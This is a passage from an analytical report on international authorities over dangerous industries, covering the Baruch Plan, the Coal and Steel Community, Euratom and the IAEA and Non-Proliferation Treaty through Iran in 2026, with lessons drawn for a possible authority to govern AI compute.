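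Computer chips may offer a counterpart to the unlicensed mine as a warning sign. CSET points out that firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan dominate the supply of equipment needed to make AI chips, while software spreads easily. An authority that owned all the largest data centres could treat any other of that size as a violation. But uranium had few other uses in 1946, whereas much of the modern economy depends on data centres. Banning private ownership of them would cost the economy far more, so an AI authority would probably have to allow many lawful sites and would again face the problem of false alarms.

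### An authority designed by a monopolist

The Soviet Union saw the proposed Authority as an American instrument. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised its delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice. He had good reason to think so, because the United States and its friends held most of the seats in the relevant UN bodies, as the vote of ten to none confirmed. Americans also had most of the practical knowledge, so the Authority would have depended on them in its early years even if it recruited carefully from other countries.

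The United States offered to give up its own veto on atomic matters. This was a real concession in law, but it would have taken little power from the United States while the majority was friendly. By contrast, Virginia accepted the same number of Senate seats as Delaware in 1787, which reduced its power from the start.

The plan was nevertheless closer to a bargain than to an imposition, because the United States did not punish the Soviet Union for refusing it. Some Americans wanted to. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum threatening to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the plan. If Truman had done this, he would have confirmed the Soviet view of the Authority.

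A state with a monopoly could try to show good faith by giving up something valuable before its rivals do. The United States could have stopped making bombs when talks began, or let foreign observers into its plants at the same time as surveyors entered the Soviet Union. Either step would have carried only a modest risk if Groves was right that the Soviet Union was twenty years behind. Stalin would probably still have refused, but that would have been much better evidence of his intentions than his refusal of terms under which the United States gave up its bombs last.

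## The European coal, steel and atomic energy communities

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and West German coal and steel under a common authority. German armies had invaded France three times since 1870, and both countries needed coal and steel to make weapons. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg went on to found the European Coal and Steel Community. In 1957 the same six states created Euratom for atomic energy. Unlike the Baruch Plan, both schemes came into force, so their records show how such an authority works once states have agreed to it.

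### From the Ruhr Authority to the Schuman Plan

The Ruhr region of western Germany had the coal that French steelworks needed, and its own steel firms had armed Germany in both world wars. The victors first tried to control the region from outside. In 1949 the United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set up an International Authority for the Ruhr, which decided how much Ruhr coal Germany had to export.

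This arrangement was unlikely to last, because the United States wanted a strong West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, note that by 1949 the United States clearly planned to create a sovereign Germany largely free of international control. France was about to lose its hold over the Ruhr and needed something to replace it.

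Jean Monnet, who ran French economic planning, drafted a proposal to replace the one-sided control of Germany with controls that France would also accept. The European Union's *Schuman declaration May 1950* (1950) calls for a High Authority "whose decisions will bind France, Germany and other member countries". In October 1951 the six powers behind the Ruhr Authority agreed to close it once the new plan took effect, according to Ophüls's *De l’Autorité internationale de la Ruhr au plan Schuman* (2003).

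Monnet had hoped for a highly independent body of planners. The Dutch insisted on a Council of Ministers to restrain it, while Italy and Belgium obtained five years of protection for their weaker industries. The six governments signed the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951, and the High Authority began work in August 1952 with Monnet as its president.

### Taxes, fines and orders to firms

The High Authority had nine members, with no more than two from the same country. They decided by majority and could not take instructions from any government. The full text of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) is in CVCE's digital archive on European integration.

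The High Authority could tax coal and steel production directly, at up to 1 per cent of its average value, and needed the Council's permission only to exceed that rate. By July 1953 it was charging 0.9 per cent. The American Congress had no such income under the Articles of Confederation.

The High Authority could also fine a firm that broke the pricing rules up to twice the value of the sales concerned, and up to four times their value for a second offence. For a cartel that restricted production, the limit was 10 per cent of annual turnover. If two firms merged without permission, the High Authority could separate them, by a forced sale if necessary.

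Officials the High Authority sent to check a firm's information had the same rights as the host country's tax inspectors. When a firm did not pay what the High Authority ordered, national officials had to collect the money through ordinary legal procedures. The government could check only that the order was genuine, and only the Community's Court of Justice could suspend collection. Firms and states could ask the Court to annul an order, but it could not normally replace the High Authority's economic assessment with its own.

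The High Authority had much less power over governments. It could declare a state in default and set a deadline. If the state missed the deadline and lost any appeal, the High Authority could withhold money from it or let the other members retaliate, but only if two-thirds of the Council agreed. Its last resort was to refer the matter back to the Council.

The High Authority's powers in a slump were also uneven. It could set minimum prices after merely consulting the Council, but to limit how much each firm produced, it had to find a "manifest crisis" and obtain the Council's approval.

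### Governments that went their own way

The common market for coal opened in February 1953 and the one for steel a few months later. The High Authority removed the most obvious forms of discrimination, such as different official prices for domestic and foreign buyers. But Alter and Steinberg find that governments often ignored the rules when jobs or industrial growth were at stake. The French government continued to control domestic steel prices, and Germany was slow to act against concentrated ownership.

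Firms also charged prices that differed from those they had to publish. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that firms broke this rule more often than they followed it, and decided to allow deviations of up to 2.5 per cent. France and Italy objected, and the Court struck down the concession. The Court could thus enforce the treaty against the High Authority more easily than the High Authority could enforce it against anyone else.

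Members sometimes obeyed unwelcome judgments, though slowly. In 1961 the Court ruled against a German government bonus to miners that lowered the industry's labour costs. Germany repealed it in 1964, after years of pressure from the High Authority.

### The coal crisis of 1958–59

The founders had worried about coal shortages, but by 1958 the Community had a surplus because customers were switching to cheap American coal and oil. Stocks at the mines rose from 7 million tonnes in 1957 to 22 million in 1958, and the Belgian and German industries suffered most. In 1959 the High Authority asked the Council to recognise a manifest crisis, so that the Authority could impose production quotas and limit imports.

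Governments judged the plan by its effect on their own economies. Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported that Ludwig Erhard, the German economics minister, preferred tariffs on coal from outside the Community, while Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal. French officials hinted that they might disobey an order to cut production, because the cut would help Belgium by putting French miners out of work.

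The Council voted on 14 May. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg supported the plan and the three larger states opposed it, according to Laybourn's report for Le Monde, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (1959). Approval needed four of the six votes, including that of a state with at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel output by value. Only France and Germany met that threshold, so the plan would have passed if either had changed sides, even over the other's objection, but not if only Italy had.

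Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired the meeting, denied that the Council was taking away the High Authority's crisis powers. He said it had only declined to let the High Authority use them for a plan that he considered too interventionist. He was right about the law, because the treaty had always required the Council's approval. But the High Authority now knew that it could not count on being able to use these powers when it most wanted to.

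Belgium, which had threatened to separate its coal market from the rest, won special help the same evening. The Council backed an increase in aid for unemployed Belgian miners from $2 million to $5 million, and the High Authority allowed Belgium to subsidise its coal. The Community therefore shared the cost of the crisis even though it could not direct production. The High Authority could have set minimum prices without the Council's approval, but these would have done little for mines whose customers could switch to oil.

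The High Authority continued to act alone where the treaty allowed. When governments failed to agree on protecting the steel market in 1963, it instructed them to apply tariffs of at least 9 per cent to imports from non-member countries. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* records that the French government disliked this use of supranational power.

The Council did approve compulsory quotas at the start of the 1980s, covering about 80 per cent of steel products. By then governments had spent years on expensive national rescues that had not worked. Alter and Steinberg suggest that governments also agreed because politicians could blame unelected officials for plant closures, and because the treaty would expire in 2002, so the new powers would not be permanent. Even with the quotas in place, governments went on subsidising their own firms.

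An AI authority that needed its members' approval to order a halt would face the same uncertainty as the High Authority did in 1959. Each government would consider how the halt would affect its own firms, and the governments with the most to lose might control the vote. Governments could instead approve the conditions for a halt in advance, but they would accept a risk that the founders of the Coal and Steel Community declined to take.

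### Euratom's powers on paper

Euratom came closer than any other working body to the ownership that the Acheson–Lilienthal report had recommended. Under the treaty signed by the six states in March 1957, the Community owned the "special fissile material" in civil use, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, but not the plants. Whoever lawfully held the material had an unlimited right to use and consume it. A German utility, for example, could put enriched uranium in its own reactor and run the reactor as it chose.

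The treaty also created a Supply Agency with the first right to buy nuclear material produced in the Community and the exclusive right to make supply contracts. In law, a power company could not import uranium from Canada without the Agency. The founders expected uranium to be scarce and wanted all users to have equal access to it.

Inspection was a more substantial power. Euratom's inspectors could enter civil sites at any time, see records and question staff. If an operator refused, Euratom's executive, the Commission, could seek an order from the president of the Court of Justice, or issue one itself in an urgent case. It could also withdraw nuclear material from a firm or place the firm under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 the European Commission, which had taken over these powers, imposed outside management on a German fuel manufacturer that had shipped enriched uranium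 to the United States without declaring it.

However, the inspectors checked only that holders used material as they had declared. Using it for weapons did not in itself breach the treaty. The inspectors had no access to material that a state was processing for defence or had placed in a military establishment, and the Community did not own this material.

### How national programmes emptied it

The defence exemption left nuclear weapons, the most dangerous use of atomic energy, outside the Community's authority. France needed this exemption because it had begun secret work towards a bomb in 1954. Monnet and his supporters wanted Euratom to be purely peaceful, and Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, was at first sympathetic. But in July 1956 he assured his parliament that the treaty would not prevent a French bomb, and France tested one in February 1960. West Germany had promised in 1954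 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, so the exemption, though open to all six member states, in practice served only France.

The civil programmes also stayed national. France developed reactors that ran on natural uranium, while German firms turned to American designs that used enriched uranium. Euratom's research centre at Ispra in Italy worked on another type, which no member adopted commercially. France wanted the six to build an enrichment plant together, but the United States was offering enriched uranium at low prices, and the others lost interest. France then built its own plant, mainly for weapons.

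In 1957 three experts appointed by the governments proposed building 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1967. But oil was cheap again within a few years of the Suez crisis, and the six built only a small part of this capacity. Uranium was also plentiful by about 1960, so the Supply Agency had nothing to ration. It let buyers and sellers negotiate directly and mostly just approved their contracts.

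France bypassed the Agency for some purchases, arguing that the supply rules had lapsed in 1965. In 1971 the Court ruled that the rules still applied and that France had broken them. The judgment preserved the Agency's legal monopoly but did not make it an active buyer of fuel.

Both communities lost influence when an expected shortage became a surplus. The same could happen to an AI authority whose power depended on distributing scarce chips. Inspection does not depend on scarcity, which may be why it outlasted Euratom's more ambitious powers.

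| Question | Coal and Steel Community | Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| Who was bound? | Six states and their coal and steel firms | The same states, and anyone holding civil nuclear material |
| What could the authority do without fresh consent? | Tax and fine firms, police cartels and set prices in a crisis, but not impose production quotas | Inspect civil sites, penalise firms and, in law, control fuel supply |
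| Could members refuse or leave? | A minority could be outvoted; the treaty had no exit clause and lasted 50 years | A minority could be outvoted on some matters; the treaty had no exit clause or end date |
| Who enforced its decisions? | National officials against firms; the Council and other members against states | The Commission, with national officials carrying out its orders |
| What did the strongest state do? | The United States stayed outside but pressed for the treaty and protected the members | The United States supplied fuel and loans; France, the leading nuclear power inside, exempted its weapons |

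### Did integration spread from one industry to the next?

The political scientist Ernst Haas offered the first major theory of these events in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). He argued that integration in one industry creates pressure to integrate others. For example, a common steel market works badly if railways charge more to carry foreign steel, so steelmakers have a reason to want common transport rules. Firms and unions also begin to lobby the new authority instead of their own governments. As they gain from it, they come to support giving it more power. This process became known as spillover.

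Some events fit the theory. In March 1951 Kurt Schumacher, the leader of the German Social Democrats, told an American official that his party would never approve the plan in its existing form, according to a US State Department telegram. Six years later the party voted for Euratom and the European Economic Community, the wider common market the six founded alongside it. Haas saw such changes as evidence that people had learned to value integration. But Schumacher had died in 1952 and the German economy had boomed, so the Coal and Steel Community may explain only part of the change.

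Coal was a harder test of the theory. Oil was displacing coal, so a policy for coal alone could not solve the problem. Haas's reasoning suggests that governments would therefore extend common rules to all energy. The High Authority proposed a common energy market from 1960 onwards, but it had no means of creating one. The compulsory steel quotas of the 1980s did not lead to wider powers either. In another steel recession in the early 1990s, firms asked for help again and governments refused.

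The six moved from coal and steel to a general common market, as Haas would have hoped. But they gave its executive weaker powers than the High Authority had, which suggests experience had made them more cautious about supranational bodies. Spillover is a better explanation of why officials and some firms kept proposing further integration than of when governments agreed to it.

### National interests and promises others could believe

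In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), Andrew Moravcsik explains European integration mainly through the decisions of national governments. In his account, each government first decides what it wants, based mainly on the economic interests of its producers. Governments then bargain, and those that need a deal least get the best terms. Finally, they delegate powers to common institutions to make their promises credible. His detailed cases begin with the negotiations of 1955, so applying his argument to the earlier Treaty of Paris extends it beyond those cases.

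The argument that governments delegate power to make their bargains credible fits the coal and steel treaty reasonably well. French steelmakers feared that German mines would charge them more than they charged German mills. A German minister could have promised equal treatment, but a later one could have broken that promise under pressure from German industry. A High Authority with the power to fine the mines made the promise easier to believe. The argument also predicts the 1959 vote against intervention, because governments that delegate to secure a particular bargain have little reason to support measures that would hurt their own producers.

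Economic interests also help explain why the six created Euratom and the European Economic Community together. France was keener on atomic cooperation and worried about free trade, while German industry wanted free trade and saw little need for Euratom. Linking the two made it easier for each government to accept the treaty it liked less.

This account is less convincing on why Germany accepted foreign authority over its most important industries in 1951. German producers stood to gain from an open market, but many opposed the anti-cartel rules. Germany signed because refusing the treaty would not have given it full control of its own industry.

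### American protection and pressure

West Germany was still occupied when the negotiations began. The United States, Britain and France kept wide powers over its industry and would not restore full sovereignty until Germany had reorganised coal and steel to their satisfaction. French security depended on NATO and on American troops in Europe.

The United States did not write the Schuman Plan. In October 1949, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had urged Schuman to take the lead on integrating West Germany (Acheson 1949, *Letter from Dean Acheson to Robert Schuman*). But the day after the plan was announced, Acheson wrote in a top-secret telegram to Washington that it came "entirely on French initiative" and that Schuman had mentioned it to him only casually (Acheson 1950, *The Secretary of State to the Acting Secretary of State*). He had little reason to mislead his own government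 about this.

American officials did more to get the treaty signed. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009) finds that Monnet had to seek help from John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, to break up German heavy industry. McCloy's lawyer, Robert Bowie, negotiated a settlement that divided 12 large steel firms into 24 and let them own mines to meet no more than 75 per cent of their coal needs. Engelsberg Ideas' *America’s role in the creation of Europe’s postwar prosperity* describes how Bowie also helped draft the treaty's rules on cartels and mergers. The essay is a tribute to Bowie and may overstate his role, but the dates support its argument. The occupying powers approved his settlement on 29 March 1951, and the six countries signed the treaty 20 days later.

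Invented values show why American policy mattered so much.

| Outcome | Value to France | Value to West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The Allies keep control of German industry | 8 | 1 |
| A common authority controls both countries' industries | 5 | 6 |
| Germany regains full control of its own | 1 | 9 |

Left to themselves, France would have held out for permanent Allied control of German industry, and Germany for an end to controls. The United States made both harder to get by refusing to support permanent control or to release German industry without reform. The common authority was each country's second choice and the best either could expect.

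American pressure alone was not enough to create a common authority. The United States also campaigned for a European Defence Community, which would have merged the armies of the six countries, and in December 1953 its secretary of state threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the plan failed. The French parliament rejected the plan in August 1954. American help could even weaken a common authority, as when the offer of cheap enriched uranium undercut the plan for a European enrichment plant.

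The communities did not depend on the occupation once they existed, either. After the occupation ended in May 1955, Germany stayed in the Coal and Steel Community and joined two more communities within three years. By then it had investments and friendly relations to protect, and it still relied on American troops for its defence.

The European communities arose with the help of a hegemon, the United States. It did not simply impose the result, since the members bargained over the terms and Britain stayed out in 1950 without punishment. But Germany would have faced continued Allied controls if it had refused, so its consent was less free than Britain's refusal. The United States also protected the six members from the Soviet Union and reassured France about a German recovery. France and Germany could place their industries under a common authority partly because a stronger state guaranteed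 the safety of both, which no state could do for the United States and China.

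## The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Euratom covered only six countries. In 1957 a much larger group of states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in 1968 they added the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Unlike the authority that the United States proposed in 1946, the IAEA leaves dangerous nuclear plants under national control and checks how states use them. Nearly every state has accepted at least some of these checks.

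### From fuel bank to inspectorate

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that states with nuclear material donate some of it to an international agency, which would store it and supply it for power, medicine and farming. This "Atoms for Peace" plan required much less of the Soviet Union than the 1946 offer had, because the Soviets would not have to admit foreign surveyors or stop making bombs.

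The IAEA statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so none of the five could block it alone. Some of its terms recall the idea of international ownership. The agency may hold donated material and acquire plants, and it may require states it helps to deposit surplus plutonium with it. But governments donated little, because suppliers such as the United States preferred to deal directly with their customers. The agency never used its power over surplus plutonium.

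Inspection became more important. The statute lets the agency apply safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. At first these covered only the agency's own projects and whatever else states asked it to inspect, so a state that built a reactor without the agency's help could keep inspectors out. Neither superpower had to open its weapons plants, so Accascina, a former UN official who wants a similar body for AI, overstates what they agreed to in writing that they created the agency because both came to prefer mutual visibility.

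### The treaty of 1968

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was meant to prevent this. It divides its members according to whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had, so they may keep their weapons but may not help other states get any.

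Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, but keeps the right to civil nuclear technology. All members promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the five weapon states accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary offers that let them withdraw material. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty, accept inspection only of particular items. A member without weapons can also withdraw material from safeguards for some military uses, such as fuelling a submarine, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

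### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin when a state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and gives it the design of each plant that handles the material. The agency's 2022 safeguards glossary says that a state must send preliminary information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build it. The agency can then work out where to take measurements and install cameras and seals.

A nuclear plant's operator keeps accounts of its material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 210 kg left. If it measures only 206 kg, 4 kg is "material unaccounted for", which could mean theft or imprecise measurement. The problem grows with the size of the plant. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, enough for several bombs.

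Inspectors therefore compare the accounts with the material itself. They count items, take samples, check seals and review camera recordings. The glossary lists ways to deceive inspectors, including false records, dummy fuel and borrowing material from another plant for the inspection.

The agency plans this work around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Inspectors should check material more often if a state could quickly turn it into metal bomb parts. The time goals below come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001).

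| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

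The agency can set longer goals for a state once it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear activities. But even the one-month goal could be too long for metal, because a state that had prepared everything else might finish the parts for a bomb before the next inspection.

The significant quantity determines the inspectors' workload. Suppose a store has 100 containers, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, and a state empties 8 of them. Inspectors who open 25 containers at random have about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one, which meets the 2001 glossary's 90 per cent standard for a "high" probability of detection. If the significant quantity were 4 kg, they would have to open 44 containers to meet the same standard.

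This is one reason the figures are controversial. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and estimates that adopting this figure would require inspections about twice as often, which an underfunded agency could hardly afford. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current values. Inspectors would then have to detect the loss of 1 kg, which in the example would mean opening 90 containers. If the critics are right, a state could divert enough material for a bomb while taking less than a significant quantity.

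Accounting tests also produce false alarms, usually at a rate of 5 per cent or less. The agency reduces this problem by investigating an alarm before accusing anyone. If two independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, both will give one in only 1 in 400 cases.

If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states and decides most matters by simple majority. It can find a state in non-compliance, call on the state to correct the breach and report the case to the UN Security Council. It can also suspend the agency's assistance and ask for the agency's materials back. The agency's General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. The agency cannot fine a state, impose trade sanctions or use force.

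### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons programme and gave inspectors unusually wide rights to search. They uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha, a complex where inspectors had been checking declared material for years.

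The inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had done little to check whether it was complete. In 1993 the agency began reviewing how to check both. It adopted some new measures under existing agreements. Others needed new consent from states, so the Board approved a model Additional Protocol for them in 1997.

A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and some factories that make nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often 24 hours, and take samples that may reveal undeclared nuclear work. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but the agency cannot require a state to accept it, and a government doing undeclared work has the most reason to refuse.

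The United States, the strongest state, later disregarded the agency's findings on Iraq. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme there. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. Their own searches later confirmed that Iraq had not revived the programme.

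### North Korea leaves and South Africa disarms

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let safeguards begin until 1992. It declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated several operations, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea announced it would leave the treaty.

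In 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty one day before the three months' notice ran out. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it declared that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. Governments never settled whether this withdrawal was lawful.

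The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose wide sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors had detected a false declaration from small traces of material years before the test, but they could not make other governments act on the finding. The treaty's exit clause also gave North Korea a legal argument for continuing its nuclear program.

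South Africa is a rare example of a state that gave up bombs it had built itself. It made six, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993. To check that South Africa had not hidden any highly enriched uranium, inspectors compared its stock with years of operating records from its enrichment plant. They found no evidence that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. The inspectors could make this check because the government gave them the records and let them visit any site they asked to see.

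South Africa decided to disarm without persuasion from the agency. De Klerk said that the threat had receded with the end of the Cold War and the departure of Cuban troops from Angola, and his government wanted to end the country's isolation. Some observers suspect that it also did not want a black-majority government to inherit the bombs. Other states had little reason to trust a government that had kept the programme secret, so the agency contributed by giving them credible evidence of disarmament.

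### Iran from 2002 to late 2026

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour. In 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers to limit its enrichment and accept extra inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the agency had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

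On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day and the United States joined in, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran had by then accumulated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, as Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities.

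The agency does not know where this uranium is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. In the quarter before the Board's meeting in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. They had not verified the uranium for 17 months, although the agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month. They have also not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

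A second war began in February 2026. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that Iran's pledge not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026)). But fighting resumed, and on 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions.

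Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn such attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that an American envoy replied to an earlier version of this argument by pointing out that inspectors had worked in Ukraine throughout the war.

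Inspectors can work in a war zone, as they have in Ukraine, but Ukraine wants them there. Iran has reason to fear that its enemies would use the inspectors' reports to choose which sites to bomb next. The Soviet Union had a similar fear in 1946. Refusing inspections would also suit a government that wanted to hide its uranium, and outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more without those inspections.

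### Outvoted on the Board, safe in the Council

Russia and China lost the vote on the Board because no member has a veto there, but both have vetoes in the Security Council. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to renew the mandate of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Russia and China vetoed the resolution, which had 11 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions. Russia had also used its veto in March 2024 to end the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea.

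In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the 2015 nuclear deal to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Most Security Council members consider the sanctions to be in force. Russia and China say that restoring them was illegal, and have kept the committee that oversees them from meeting. Other governments can still apply the sanctions and could form their own monitoring team, as some did for North Korea, but they cannot make Russia or China cooperate.

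A permanent member can therefore protect both itself and its partners. The five rarely need this protection for their own weapons, because the treaty allows them to have nuclear arms and exempts most of their plants from inspection. But if the Board did find one of them in breach of an agreement, that state could veto any penalty proposed in the Council.

The treaty's negotiators could hardly have given the agency its own power to punish. Nuclear-armed states would not have let a majority of the Board order sanctions or an attack on them, and many smaller states would have feared that this power would serve the superpowers. Separating inspection from punishment also makes it easier for a government to admit inspectors, though Iran's experience in June 2025 made that separation less reassuring.

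| Question | States without nuclear weapons | The five recognised weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Who was bound? | Nearly all states, which promise not to acquire nuclear weapons | The five, which promise not to spread them and to negotiate on disarmament |
| What could the authority do without fresh consent? | Inspect peaceful nuclear material and find a breach by majority vote, but wider access needs the Additional Protocol | Inspect only facilities that the state has offered |
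| Could members refuse or leave? | They could stay out, or leave on three months' notice | The same, and each could veto action by the Security Council |
| Who enforced its decisions? | The Security Council when its permanent members allowed it, and otherwise individual states | Nobody |
| What did the strongest state do? | The United States pressed other states to join and sometimes acted without the agency | It drafted the treaty with the Soviet Union and kept its own weapons |

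### Why so many states accepted unequal rules

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the two superpowers worked together to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else. Invented figures show why rivals might do this. Suppose each superpower gains 2 by helping an ally build a bomb but loses 5 if its rival helps one of its own allies. If both help, each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had. But each does best by helping its ally while the other holds back, so both benefit from a common rule and inspectors who can check whether allies obey it.

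The negotiations fit this account. In the early 1960s the United States was promoting a joint NATO nuclear force that would have included West Germany, and the Soviet Union strongly opposed it. The United States dropped the idea, and in August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts of the treaty. In the following decade the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to a bomb. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

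The collusion account also explains how the United States and the Soviet Union could agree in 1968 after failing in 1946. The treaty's main restrictions fell on other states, so neither had to disarm first or open its weapons plants to inspectors. But collusion is a weaker explanation for the support of states that wanted such limits themselves. Ireland began campaigning for a treaty at the United Nations in 1958, and in 1967 Latin American governments signed an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of their region.

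On another reading, states without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty for their own security. A government may give up the bomb to avoid living beside a neighbour that has one, provided it can be sure the neighbour is keeping the same promise. Argentina and Brazil had both run secret nuclear programmes, but in 1991, before either had joined the treaty, they set up a joint inspection agency that the superpowers had not imposed.

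The bargain looks worse when judged by what the weapon states owe in return. They still have large arsenals more than 50 years after promising to negotiate on disarmament, and India, which considers the treaty discriminatory, has always refused to join. Some members also had little freedom to refuse. West Germany relied on American troops for its defence, so its signature is poor evidence of what it would have chosen alone. The treaty was probably a bargain for some countries and collusion for others, but only collusion explains why the rules exempt the states that wrote them.

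In *Nuclear Authority* (2015), Robert Brown argues that the agency has gained authority of its own. States turned to it for neutral expertise they could not get from one another, and they came to let it judge matters vital to their security. The changes after 1991 partly support him. The agency began collecting environmental samples and asking for plant designs earlier, without waiting for a new treaty. It also contradicted the American case for war in 2003, so it was not merely an instrument of the United States.

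However, the agency gained most of its power to search beyond declared sites from the Additional Protocol, which states can refuse. It has much more authority to judge whether a state has kept its promises than to order that state to change course. Iran's conduct since 2025 is a hard case for Brown's argument, because Iran has kept inspectors away from its most dangerous material for well over a year. Even so, Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it had a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). That is some evidence that Iran still accepts the obligation in principle, although it gave up nothing by saying so.

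## Firms under a common authority: nuclear operators and internet names

The IAEA checks that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons, but it cannot make a power company run its reactors safely. In the United States, power companies set up their own body to do part of that job. The internet's system of names also depends on a private body, which firms in most countries obey although no treaty gave it any powers. The two cases help show when firms will accept a common authority and whether a state has to back it.

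### Hostages of one another

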